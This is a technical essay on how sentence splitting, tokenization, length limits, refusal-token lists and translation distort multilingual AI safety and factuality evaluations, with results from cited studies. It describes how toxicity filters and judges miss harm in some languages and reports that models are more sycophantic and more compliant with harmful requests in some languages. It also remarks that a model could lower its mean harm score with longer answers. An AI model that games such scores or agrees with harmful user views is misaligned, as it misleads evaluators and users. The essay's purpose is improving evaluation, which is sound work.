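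In *Segment Any Text*, Frohmann, Sterner and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further. They continued training their model, SaT, on sentences that were already split, and removed capitals, punctuation and spaces from some of the text. SaT also doesn't need the language specified in advance. The table gives F1 scores, calculated here from sentence boundaries instead of words and averaged over up to three collections of text.

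| Language | SaT, general version | SaT, adapted to each collection | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 96.7 | 95.2 |
| Finnish | 96.9 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Chinese | 88.9 | 94.9 | 82.0 |
| Japanese | 88.1 | 94.4 | 64.7 |
| Arabic | 80.7 | 86.3 | 78.2 |
| Thai | 72.9 | 73.7 | 66.0 |

Finnish is agglutinative and scores as well as English, so long chains of suffixes don't seem to make sentences harder to find. Scores for Chinese and Japanese rise nearly to the English level after adaptation, but scores for Thai hardly improve.

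The Japanese average also combines very different scores for different types of text. In tests by Minixhofer and colleagues, PySBD, a splitter with hand-written rules, scored 97.9 on carefully edited Japanese sentences and 42.9 on a noisy collection that includes subtitles. Chatbots usually punctuate their answers properly, so a few rules about 。 would probably be enough for most Japanese responses. If a harness fails to split them, that is an ordinary bug a developer could fix in an afternoon.

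Arabic is harder to split into sentences because writers often leave out full stops. *Arabic Sentence Segmentation Across Genres and Punctuation Conditions* (Elkholy, Elmadani et al., 2026) found no punctuation at 39% of the sentence boundaries in a corpus of eight types of writing. Punkt scored an F1 of 65.2 on the original text and 6.8 on the same text without punctuation or paragraph breaks. But poetry and exam questions account for much of the missing punctuation. In Wikipedia articles, which are probably closer to a chatbot's prose, only 3% of the boundaries lacked punctuation.

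A large language model can be worse at splitting text into sentences than a smaller model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 76.2 on the original Arabic text and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.8, while a much smaller grammar-analysis model trained on the same corpus scored 91.2. Part of that lead may come from learning how the corpus's annotators divide sentences.

### Do Thai readers agree?

Thai writers put spaces between sentences, but also inside them, for example around names and numbers. *Thai Sentence-Breaking for Large-Scale SMT* (Slayden, Hwang and Schwartz, 2010) therefore treats the task as deciding which spaces end a sentence. In its test data, taken from ORCHID, a corpus of Thai technical writing, only 2,133 of 7,227 spaces ended a sentence. Che and colleagues' shortcut of treating every space as the end of a sentence would be wrong for about 70% of these spaces.

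These proportions also inflate some accuracy figures. A program that never ended a sentence would label 70.5% of the spaces correctly. Slayden and colleagues' splitter labelled 91.2% correctly, which corresponds to an F1 of about 85 for sentence endings.

The same caution applies to current tools. *ThaiTrees* (Rutherford and Thientong, 2026) used CRFcut, a sentence splitter from the PyThaiNLP toolkit, to build a large corpus of Thai grammar, and cited accuracies of 87% on ORCHID and 82% on transcripts of TED talks. Minixhofer and colleagues tested PyThaiNLP's splitter on ORCHID and got an F1 of 55.6. They may have used a different version or setting, but the same splitter can have a high accuracy and a much lower F1.

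The definition of a sentence also seems to vary between Thai collections. Minixhofer and colleagues' model scored 67.9 on ORCHID without adaptation, but only 51.8 after they used their more flexible method to adapt it to another Thai collection.

Human readers may also disagree about where a Thai sentence ends. In *Thoughts on word and sentence segmentation in Thai*, Aroonmanakun (2007) calls the sentence boundary "fuzzy" and proposes dividing texts into clauses instead. He also asked Thai speakers to mark sentence breaks, and Slayden and colleagues describe the result as "varying degrees of consensus" but give no figures. *The Annotation Guideline of LST20 Corpus* (Boonkwan, Luantangsrisuk and colleagues, 2020) describes a large Thai corpus that marks clauses and sentences in separate layers.

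Thai annotators can agree closely on other boundaries if they have clear rules. For *khammoon* (2026), three trained annotators divided Thai text into morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Their Fleiss' kappa was about 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Punctuation also helps annotators agree. In *Evaluating Sentence Segmentation and Word Tokenization Systems on Estonian Web Texts* (2020), annotators agreed most on sentences marked by punctuation and least on those they had to identify from grammar alone.

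A splitter's F1 of 73 on Thai is hard to interpret without a similar figure for how often Thai readers agree on where sentences end. The splitter would be poor if two readers matched each other 95% of the time, but almost as good as a person if they matched 75% of the time. In the second case, better engineering could not bring Thai up to the English score.

Some developers take sentence boundaries from English. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes a splitter for about 200 languages, trained on English sentences that were machine-translated and rejoined. *scb-mt-en-th-2020* (2020) describes a Thai splitter trained partly on translated product reviews in the same way. A Thai sentence is then whatever an English sentence becomes in translation. This is useful for comparing languages because the units hold similar content, but the boundaries may not match how Thai writers organise their text.

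### Toxicity filters that read one sentence at a time

By default, the toxic-language validator in Guardrails AI, an open-source library for checking chatbot output, evaluates each sentence separately. It splits the response with NLTK's sentence tokenizer without specifying a language, so Punkt uses its English model. A classifier then scores each sentence, and the response fails if any score exceeds the threshold. If the developer has chosen automatic repair, the validator deletes the flagged sentences and returns the rest.

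LLM Guard, a similar library, scores the whole text by default. It also has a sentence mode, which uses the same NLTK function and acts on the highest score.

Suppose a response has five sentences and one of them is an insult. In English, Guardrails AI's repair would remove the insult and keep the other four sentences. It would treat the same response in Japanese as a single sentence, so the user would lose the entire answer if the classifier flagged the insult and would receive the insult if it didn't.

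Better sentence splitting alone wouldn't make either filter work in Japanese, because their default classifiers were trained on English comments. Splitting matters more to a developer who has already switched to a multilingual classifier and assumes the rest of the program works in other languages.

### Scoring by the mean or by the worst sentence

An evaluator who has a label for each sentence can combine the labels in two ways. Let d(sᵢ) be 1 if the detector marks sentence i as harmful and 0 if not, and let n be the number of sentences.

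- Mean: (1/n) × Σ d(sᵢ), the share of pieces that are harmful
- Worst sentence: max d(sᵢ), which is 1 if any piece is harmful

The table shows the results of applying both rules to the response with one harmful sentence out of five. In every row except the last, the detector is assumed to label every piece correctly.

| How the program splits the response | Pieces | Mean | Worst sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
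| Correctly | 5 | 20% | harmful |
| Cuts a harmless sentence in two | 6 | 17% | harmful |
| Joins two harmless sentences | 4 | 25% | harmful |
| Joins all four harmless sentences | 2 | 50% | harmful |
| Not at all, and the detector notices the harm | 1 | 100% | harmful |
| Not at all, and the detector misses the harm | 1 | 0% | harmless |

Every splitting error changes the mean sentence score because the total is divided by the number of sentences. The worst-sentence score stays the same as long as the detector can recognise the harm in a longer piece of text and the splitter doesn't cut the harmful sentence into parts that look harmless.

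Detectors can miss harm in longer pieces, though, because the surrounding harmless text dilutes the signal or pushes it past the classifier's length limit. Suppose the detector always recognises the harmful sentence on its own, but only 70% of the time in an unsplit response. Over 100 such responses in each language, the mean is 20% in English and 70% in Japanese, while worst-sentence scoring gives 100% in English and 70% in Japanese. The same splitting failure therefore makes the model look much more harmful in Japanese than in English under the mean, but safer under worst-sentence scoring.

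Worst-sentence scoring also has a weakness, because each extra piece adds a chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it flags a harmless response of n pieces with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 2%, that is 9.6% for five English sentences and 2% for an unsplit Japanese response. In a test with ordinary prompts, that difference could be larger than the true harm rate. Averaging the pieces' results instead would give an expected score of 2% in both languages.

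For safety scores, using the worst sentence is still better than using the mean. One set of instructions for a weapon is dangerous however much harmless text surrounds it, and a model could lower its mean score by writing longer answers. The false alarms are also easier to correct, because an evaluator can run the detector on harmless responses in each language, measure how many it flags, and adjust the threshold. Correcting the mean would require knowing how the splitter had divided every response.

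### From sentences to claims

Factuality scores often start by splitting a response into sentences. FActScore, introduced in 2023 to check biographies written by language models, does this with NLTK, then has a language model break each sentence into short factual claims. The score is the share of those claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports.

If the splitter fails, the language model receives the whole response and has to list every claim at once. It might be just as thorough, or it might leave some out. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, 14 of them true, so the correct score is 70%. If the language model lists only the eight most prominent claims, such as the person's job and nationality, and seven are true, the score rises to 88%. The model that wrote the biography would look more accurate in Japanese only because the scorer had skipped the obscure details.

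This example is invented, and sentence splitting may not be the main problem in practice. *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (2024) found that no language model it tested gave consistent scores across languages with different amounts of training data. Wikipedia's limited coverage in many languages also caused errors. A true claim about a Thai politician could count as unsupported because the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it.

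*Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) compares biographies in different languages by their claims. It splits the biographies into sentences with SaT, but treats sentence counts only as a secondary signal because sentence segmentation is "inherently less stable across languages". It adjusts its token counts for differences between languages, but not its sentence counts, because there are too few suitable translated texts to calculate an adjustment. Evaluators should be equally careful with other figures that depend on counting sentences, including scores on IFEval's sentence-count instructions.

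### When a judge can read the whole response

Judge models can now read a complete response and decide whether it is harmful, which makes much of this sentence splitting unnecessary. Neuwinger and colleagues judged complete responses this way in 60 languages, without having to decide what counts as a sentence in Thai. If an evaluator needs only one label per response, splitting adds a possible source of error and has little benefit.

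A filter that runs while the model is still writing can hold back each English sentence, check it and then show it to the user. If the filter relies on Punkt, it finds no sentence endings in a Japanese response, so it either delays the whole answer or lets text through unchecked. For Japanese, the developer can make it split the text at 。 as well. For Thai, it could split at every space, but some pieces would then be only a name or a number.

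A developer could also check overlapping blocks of a fixed length, so that a phrase cut in half in one block is complete in the next. Evidence from machine translation suggests that rough cuts can work quite well in Thai. Minixhofer and colleagues gave older translation models ten-sentence Thai paragraphs and scored the English output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The score was 4.4 for whole paragraphs, 21.4 for ten blocks of equal length, 22.6 for sentences found by their best splitter and 27.1 for sentences with the correct boundaries. In Japanese, equal blocks scored only 9.0, against 16.2 for the splitter. Toxicity detection is a different task, so a developer would need to test overlapping blocks before relying on them.

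Smaller units are also useful for locating harm, for example to delete one passage or show a reviewer where to look. A judge model could quote the passage, but the program would then have to find the quotation in the response, and models don't always copy text exactly. When Frohmann and colleagues told two models to split song lyrics without changing them, Llama 3 8B altered 1.5% of the characters and Cohere's Command R altered 2%. Numbering the pieces and asking the judge for the number of the harmful one is safer. The pieces don't have to be sentences, so in Thai they could be the clauses that Aroonmanakun proposed.

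Claim checking needs units smaller than a response too, because a biography can be right about a birthplace and wrong about a prison term. A capable model can extract claims from the whole text at once, but it may skip some without anyone noticing. If the model works through numbered clauses or blocks instead, the program can check that it has extracted the claims from each one, even if Thai readers would disagree about where the sentences end.

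## Subword tokens and length limits

Judging whole responses works only if no length limit cuts them short. Harnesses usually limit both the model's output and the detector's input, measured in subword tokens. The same text takes more tokens in some languages, so a single limit allows less content in those languages.

### Why English text takes fewer tokens

Most tokenizers come from a procedure called byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate it with the text "she_shakes_shoes", where underscores stand for spaces:

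1. s and h become "sh", which occurs three times.
2. The underscore and "sh" become "_sh", which occurs twice.
3. e and s become "es", which also occurs twice.

On real data, merging continues until the list reaches a set size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens. English makes up most of the text, so most merges produce English words and parts of words.

Many tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters. A Thai, Chinese or Japanese character takes three bytes, so a character without its own token is split into two or three tokens. Churchill and Skiena found that the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has tokens covering about 1,060 different three-byte characters, and GPT-4o's covers about 4,560.

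Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained tokenizers of equal size on equal amounts of text and varied only the share of French. A French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English translation when the training text contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when the training text was 25% French. Increasing the share beyond 25% brought little improvement and meant that English texts needed more tokens.

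Spaces also affect subword tokens, because developers normally split text at spaces first and allow merges only within the pieces. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found that removing this restriction substantially reduced the differences between languages, while training on translations of the same texts did not. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a related problem in tokenizers whose splitting pattern accepts only letters. A Hindi vowel sign then ends the word, as it does with Python's `\w`, and no merge can cross the break. GPT-4o's tokenizer avoids this by counting vowel signs as part of the word.

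### Tokens per word, per character and per text

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, works well for comparing two tokenizers on the same English text, but comparisons between languages also depend on how many words each language uses to say the same thing. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 1.22 tokens per English word and 1.44 per French word, or 18% more. When Serval counted tokens for the same news articles in both languages, French needed 36% more, presumably because the French translations also had more words.

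In Turkish the error is reversed, and fertility (tokens per word) overstates how many tokens a text needs compared with English. "I cannot answer this question" has five words in English and three in Turkish. If each version took six tokens, fertility would be 1.2 in English and 2.0 in Turkish.

Text written without spaces between words has no simple word count. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) calls fertility, the number of tokens per word, undefined for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese, and reports tokens per character instead. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, also counts characters for these scripts. He gets 0.37 tokens per character for Thai with Google's Gemma 3 and 1.3 tokens per word for English with OpenAI's gpt-oss, and warns that such figures can't be compared across languages because their units differ.

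Using characters for every language doesn't solve this. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that Chinese needs 3.8 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-4o and GPT-5, based on a comparison of average characters per token. But a Chinese text has far fewer characters than its English translation, about a third as many in the example sentence from earlier sections. Dividing 3.8 by three to adjust for this gives about 1.27, close to Serval's count of 1.26 on translated news.

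A fair comparison needs the same content in both languages:

P = tokens in the translation / tokens in the English text

The table shows this ratio for three tokenizers. The figures in brackets show how much content fits into 512 tokens, measured in English tokens. The Thai figures come from *The Vocabulary Tax* (Singkul, 2026), which used 1,000 translated sentences. The others come from *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026), which used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the Thai row is only roughly comparable with the rest.

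| Language | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o and GPT-5 (2024) | Qwen 2.5 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 (512) | 1.00 (512) | 1.00 (512) |
| Chinese | 1.70 (301) | 1.13 (453) | 0.90 (569) |
| Swahili | 1.98 (259) | 1.42 (361) | 1.98 (259) |
| Korean | 2.43 (211) | 1.36 (376) | 1.46 (351) |
| Japanese | 2.58 (198) | 1.91 (268) | 1.54 (332) |
| Thai | 4.03 (127) | 1.84 (278) | 2.36 (217) |

Câmara's languages don't include Turkish. Like Turkish, Swahili and Basque are agglutinative and use the Latin alphabet. Serval found a ratio of 1.61 for Basque with GPT-4o's tokenizer, so Turkish may fall in a similar range. Turkish tokens often don't match the suffixes. In *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025), the tokenizers of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 split Turkish words at only about half of the boundaries between their meaningful parts.

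The differences were larger in 2023, when researchers whom Serval cites found ratios of up to 15. Newer tokenizers have lowered the ratios for Thai and Chinese a lot. Gemma 3, released in 2025, has a ratio of 1.53 for Thai and 1.09 for Chinese, and DeepSeek's current tokenizer uses slightly fewer tokens for Chinese than for English. But progress also depends on the developer. Khmer has a ratio of 2.4 with Gemma 3 but 14.3 with the tokenizer of Mistral's current models.

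Character encoding can also distort the count. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Câmara got a Vietnamese ratio of 3.56, while Churchill and Skiena got 1.50 on another text. Câmara's copy of the declaration probably stores accents as separate characters. Of the six tokenizers he tested that could process Vietnamese, only Qwen's gave a low ratio (1.47), and its software merges letters with their accents before counting.

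### What fits into a token limit

If a text needs P times as many tokens as its English version, a limit of T tokens allows as much content as T/P tokens of English. At a ratio of 2.5, a 512-token limit is equivalent to about 205 tokens of English. For Thai with GPT-4's tokenizer, the same limit is equivalent to 127 tokens of English, or about 100 English words, compared with the 415 that fit when the text is in English.

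*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) points out that the ratio compares a tokenizer with its own English count, so a tokenizer that is inefficient in English looks better than it is. For example, Serval measured a Chinese ratio of 1.15 for Claude's newest tokenizer, lower than GPT-4o's 1.26. But Claude's tokenizer used 84,000 tokens for the English articles, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000. A 512-token limit therefore holds over a third less English text with Claude than with the others.

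The amount of text a token limit allows can also change between versions of a model. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produce roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than earlier ones. An evaluator who upgrades the model but keeps the old limit therefore allows about 23% less text.

### Answers cut off before the end

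A model often starts a harmful answer with an introduction or a warning. Suppose this opening takes 150 tokens in English and the instructions follow it. A 512-token limit leaves room for some of the instructions in English. In Thai, with GPT-4's tokenizer, 512 tokens hold only as much text as 127 English tokens, so the response ends before the first instruction.

How this changes the score depends on what the limit cuts off and on the detector. The last column assumes a list of refusal phrases that works in the response's language:

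| The part cut off | Judge that looks for harmful content | List of refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions after a long introduction | counts the attack as failed (wrong) | counts it as successful (right) |
| A refusal after a long discussion | counts the attack as failed (right) | counts it as successful (wrong) |

The same limit can therefore make a model look safer in Thai with one detector and less safe with another. Most refusals come early in a response, so with a judge model the limit's usual effect is probably to hide harm.

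HarmBench fixes the length limit because attack success depends on it even in English. One fixed limit doesn't solve this problem across languages, because it effectively gives each language a different limit.

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a length limit cut off responses in a safety evaluation. They split each harmful request into an instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful content, such as exploiting a security hole. They put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish, giving nine combinations, and kept the rest of the prompt in English.

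At 1,024 tokens, the limit cut off 10.0% of one model's responses, and this share varied by 6.8 percentage points between the combinations. At 4,096 tokens, it cut off 0.8%, and the share ranged from 0.4% to 1.9% with no detectable link to the combination. The limit cut off none of the responses from DeepSeek, another model in the study.

A spread of 6.8 points is large for this study, because Zhou and colleagues were trying to measure main differences in refusal of about 5.3 points. The spread may not have shifted the refusal rates by that much, since a short refusal fits into 1,024 tokens in any of these languages. The rate of harmful answers was more at risk because those answers are longer.

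Tokenization alone probably doesn't explain the spread. Current tokenizers have fairly low token ratios for Chinese and Spanish, so the model may also have written longer answers to some combinations. Multiplying each language's limit by its token ratio would not correct for longer answers. It is safer to set a high limit and report how many responses reached it in each language.

Neuwinger and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens. Even for text that takes 4.03 times as many tokens as its English equivalent, this limit leaves as much room as about 2,000 tokens would in English, which is enough for most answers. The limit is a bigger concern for models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning can use up the tokens before the answer begins.

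### Classifiers that stop reading

A detector can also have its own length limit. BERT, the 2018 language model behind many older text classifiers, accepts at most 512 tokens. If a program cuts longer texts to fit, the classifier labels them based only on the beginning.

Classifiers that read the prompt and the response together reach their length limit sooner. In English, a 100-token prompt and a 300-token response fit within a 512-token limit. At a Thai-to-English token ratio of 1.84, the Thai versions need 184 and 552 tokens, so only the first 59% of the response fits. If the harmful part is in the last third, the classifier never receives it. Raising the generation limit doesn't help, because it only lets the model write more text that the classifier won't read.

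The size of this problem depends on the classifier's tokenizer, not the tested model's. According to Singkul, XLM-R, a multilingual model that developers often use for classifiers, has a Thai ratio of only 1.06. Its token limit therefore holds almost as much Thai as English.

A very low ratio is a warning sign that the tokenizer may be losing text rather than encoding it efficiently. English BERT has a Thai ratio of 0.17, meaning it produces about a sixth as many tokens in Thai as in English. Its tokenizer splits text at spaces and replaces any piece it can't build from its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so a whole Thai phrase can become one token. The text then fits easily within the limit, but the classifier can't tell an insult from a greeting if both have become unknown tokens.

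Câmara calls this unknown-token collapse and leaves out the ratios it affects. Churchill and Skiena seem to have missed a case of it. They report a Chinese ratio of 0.29 for Google's T5 and suggest that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. But their breakdown of that vocabulary shows only ten three-byte characters, so it can hardly contain more than ten Chinese characters. Unknown tokens are a much more likely explanation.

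### Refusals read from the first token

Some researchers measure refusal without generating a response. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they check how likely the model is to start its response with a token that typically opens a refusal. This avoids length limits, but the researchers have to know which tokens those are.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, define the score as:

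refusal score = log(Σ p_t for t in R) − log(Σ p_t for t not in R)

R is the set of refusal tokens and p_t is the probability that the response starts with token t. If the refusal tokens have a combined probability of 90%, the score is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At 50% it is 0, and at 10% it is −2.2.

They did not translate an English list. They gave each model harmful and harmless prompts in each of 14 languages, and chose the most frequent first tokens that were distinctive of its responses to the harmful ones. These are the results for six of the languages:

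| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I, As | I, It | I |
| Chinese | 我 (I) | 我 (I), 很 (very) | 我 (I) |
| Japanese | 申し (start of "sorry"), 私は (I) | 申し訳 (start of "sorry"), 私は (I) | 私は (I) |
| Korean | 죄 (start of "sorry") | 죄 (start of "sorry") | 저 (I) |
| Thai | ขอ (start of "sorry"), ฉ (first letter of "I") | ฉัน (I) | ฉ (first letter of "I") |
| Yoruba | Mo (I) | Mi, Emi (forms of "I") | I |

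A list of refusal tokens made for one model can fail on another in the same language. In Thai, Gemma 2 starts its refusals with the whole word ฉัน ("I"), while Llama's refusal token is only the first letter, ฉ. If Gemma gives ฉัน a probability of 90% and ฉ a probability of 0.1%, its refusal score is 2.2 with its own list and −6.9 with Llama's. Judged by the second score, Gemma would appear to almost never refuse. For Yoruba, Llama's refusal token is the English word "I", so Llama apparently tends to refuse Yoruba requests in English. A researcher who used only Yoruba tokens would miss these refusals.

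Many of these tokens are also ordinary ways to begin an answer. 私は can open a self-introduction, and a story might start with "I". 很 begins both 很抱歉 ("very sorry") and 很高兴 ("very happy"), and ขอ can begin "thank you" as well as "sorry". The tokens were distinctive for the prompts Wang and colleagues used, but they could be less so with other harmless prompts.

A refusal can also start with a word that is not on any of the Japanese lists, such as この ("this") in the Japanese example sentence. Adding この would catch that refusal, but would also raise the score of any answer that begins with "this". Wang and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that models complied with by running a classifier on responses translated into English.

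### Scores based on probability

Other measures use L, the logarithm of the probability of a whole text. Word perplexity divides L by the number of words, which makes unspaced languages look worse. Perplexity per token, exp(−L/N), divides L by the number of tokens, N, and can make these languages look better. For example, if L is −10 for a sentence in both English and Thai, perplexity per token is 5.3 with six English tokens and 1.5 with 24 Thai tokens, which is about how many GPT-4's tokenizer would need.

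Tokenization can also change L itself. *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (Gambardella, Kojima and colleagues, 2025) tests the Japanese grammar rule that a speaker can say "I am cold" but has to say that someone else "seems cold". It compares the median perplexity of correct and incorrect sentences about "my mother", using ten adjectives for feelings.

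For five of the ten, Llama 3's tokenizer had to split characters into bytes when the adjective took the ending for "seems", and the model gave these bytes very low probabilities. The table shows its perplexity with all ten adjectives and with the five that it tokenized well:

| Sentence | All adjectives | Well-tokenized adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| "My mother seems cold" (correct) | 37,000 | 1,300 |
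| "My mother is cold" (incorrect in Japanese) | 6,900 | 3,900 |

Llama 3 appeared to prefer the incorrect form when tested with all the adjectives. Restricting the test to well-tokenized adjectives cut perplexity for the correct sentences by a factor of 28, and the model then preferred the correct form.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization, because the adjectives change too. It also includes very few adjectives. When Gambardella and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3 to translate "My mother is in pain", the model made the grammatical error in all 100 attempts, although "pain" was one of the well-tokenized adjectives. Poor tokenization may contribute to these errors, but it can't be the only cause.

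Safety researchers use probabilities to make a model choose between two fixed replies. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 38 languages this way. One reply agreed with the user's biased or harmful opinion, and the other refused or disagreed. They calculated L/N for both and counted the model as sycophantic (too ready to agree) if the agreeing reply scored higher. Mistral 7B's sycophancy rate was 28.0% in languages with a lot of training data and 57.2% in five languages that are almost absent from chatbot training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

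This method needs no refusal detector, and it works even if the model can't write a coherent answer in the language. If the tokenizer splits both replies equally finely, the choice doesn't depend on the token count. But if it splits one more finely, dividing by tokens can change the result, as in this invented example:

| | Agreeing reply | Disagreeing reply |
|---|---|---|
| L | −24 | −20 |
| Tokens | 16 | 10 |
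| Characters | 20 | 20 |
| L per token | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| L per character | −1.2 | −1.0 |

The disagreeing reply is about 55 times as probable, but the agreeing one has the higher score per token. This can happen when a rare character is split into three tokens, because the second and third are often easy to predict after the first and raise the average.

Shah and colleagues conclude that high fertility (many tokens per word) helps cause sycophancy. Their evidence is weak, because they counted tokens per space-separated word, even in Khmer, Lao and Burmese, where a "word" can be a whole phrase. Languages with high fertility also tend to have little training data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compares models' internal states across languages. In that paper, fertility was no longer linked to one of two measures after the analysis accounted for how common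 each language is on the web.

Chance is also a simpler explanation for part of the increase. A model that doesn't understand a language should choose the agreeing reply about half the time, and the average rates in the five rarest languages ranged from 35% to 57%. But chance alone can't explain rates above 70%, which several models reached on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Those models may have a real tendency to agree, or the agreeing replies may have had an advantage because of their length or tokenization.

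Dividing by the number of characters or bytes would remove the direct effect of the token count, because a text has the same number of characters whichever tokenizer is used. Singkul used bits per character to compare language models before and after removing unused tokens from their vocabularies. Singkul also used probability per character to choose between answers to a reading test.

Dividing by the number of characters doesn't make scores comparable across languages. If L is −10 for both "I cannot answer this question." and its Chinese translation, the English sentence has 0.48 bits per character and the Chinese one 1.44, because the Chinese sentence has a third as many characters. Dividing by length also doesn't correct a low L. In the Japanese test, Llama 3 assigned low probabilities to the sentences with split characters, and no choice of divisor changes those probabilities.

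For forced choices, an evaluator can calculate the result per token and per character from the same stored probabilities. If the gap between languages differs much between the two calculations, at least part of it comes from the scoring. Testing the model on pairs of harmless replies with an obvious right answer would show whether it understands the language well enough to choose.

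## Translation and judge models as replacements for string rules

An evaluator who wants to stop searching Thai responses for English phrases can translate the phrases, translate the responses, or have a judge model read the Thai. Each replacement removes some assumptions about language and keeps others:

| Replacement | What it no longer needs | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the phrase list | refusals in English | fixed wording, matching characters, replies in the expected language |
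| Translate the response and grade it in English | a detector for each language | a translation that preserves refusals and harmful details |
| Have a judge model read the original | fixed wording, word and sentence boundaries | a judge that knows the language, a definition of refusal that fits it, a program that reads the verdict correctly |

### garak's translation option

garak's *Translation Support* describes how the scanner, whose refusal detectors are English-only, can test models in other languages. The user sets up a separate translator for each direction, for example English to Japanese and Japanese to English, and a run needs both to proceed. garak translates keywords into the target language. Most of its classifiers are English models, so for those detectors it translates the responses back.

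Keywords lose their context when a program translates them one at a time. A natural Turkish translation of "I cannot" is yapamam ("I can't do it"), which doesn't occur in yardımcı olamam ("I can't help") or cevaplayamam ("I can't answer"). A translated list also misses refusals that aren't in the language of the prompt. In one of the Japanese tests by Vij and colleagues, 62% of the outputs were in English. If refusals were equally common in both languages, a list with only Japanese phrases could have found at most 38% of them.

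The documentation also describes the feature as "strongly coupled" to English for sentence detection. If an English splitter finds no sentence endings in a Japanese response, the translator may receive the response as one long block. Older translation models handled such blocks badly in tests by Minixhofer and colleagues. Language codes may also cause trouble, as one of garak's configuration examples uses "ja" for Japanese in one direction and "jap" in the other.

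### Compliance rates from translated responses

Wang and colleagues, who compiled the lists of first refusal tokens in 14 languages, used translation to measure how often models complied with harmful requests. They translated 572 English prompts with Google Translate, translated the responses back into English, and had the classifier WildGuard label them. These are the compliance rates for five of the languages:

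| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |

Of these five languages, Korean and Japanese have the highest rates for all three models. Annotators noticed indirect refusals in both languages, so WildGuard may have counted some polite refusals as compliance after translation.

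This probably doesn't explain most of Llama's Korean rate. If every Korean response from Gemma that WildGuard labelled as compliance was really a refusal, the method missed 7.9% of Gemma's refusals. The same miss rate would raise Llama's compliance from 1.9%, its English level, to about 9.6%, far below its Korean rate of 29.2%. Either Llama words its refusals much less directly than Gemma, or many of its Korean responses weren't refusals.

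An evaluator could partly check for translation errors by translating the English responses into Korean and back before grading them. If the English score changed, translation would be the cause. But this check would miss the problem with politeness, because a direct English refusal usually stays direct in translation.

### What translation does to an indirect refusal

The next table gives two plausible translations for each of three invented refusals. A search for "I can't" finds all three translations in the last column and none in the middle column.

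| Refusal | Literal translation | Freer translation |
|---|---|---|
| Korean 도와드리기 어렵습니다. | It is difficult to help you. | I can't help you. |
| Japanese その方法はお教えできません。 | That method cannot be taught. | I can't tell you how to do that. |
| Thai ไม่สะดวกให้ข้อมูลนี้ครับ | It is not convenient to give this information. | I can't give you this information. |

A trained classifier would probably recognise more of the literal versions. But it has no way to identify "It is difficult to help you" as a conventional Korean refusal rather than a remark before an attempt to help.

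Translation can also make an answer look like a refusal, because a translator has to add the subjects that Japanese and Korean leave out. If a model explains that the user can't legally do something and the translator adds "I" as the subject, the explanation turns into "I can't do that".

A translation may also be more coherent than the original. Vij and colleagues describe a Telugu response that the annotator found incomprehensible, but the annotator's attempt at an English version reads like an ordinary biography of a film star. If a machine translator made garbled instructions for a crime coherent in the same way, the detector could label nonsense as a harmful answer. Translation can also make text sound milder. In the Malay prompts, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it.

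### Government institutes compare a judge with people

A judge model that reads responses in their original language avoids translation, but it may not understand the language well enough. The joint exercise that Vij and colleagues describe tested this in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override the model's instructions. A third model and human annotators separately judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

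The judge disagreed with the annotators most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, the rate was 5% or less. The amount of training data can't be the only reason for these differences, since French has far more than Swahili, which had a lower rate. The annotators also differed between languages, and some may have been stricter than others.

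The Japanese team published detailed counts for 400 responses from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, according to annotators | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, found by the judge | 67 (44%) | 150 (67%) |
| Unacceptable responses, according to annotators | 81 | 30 |
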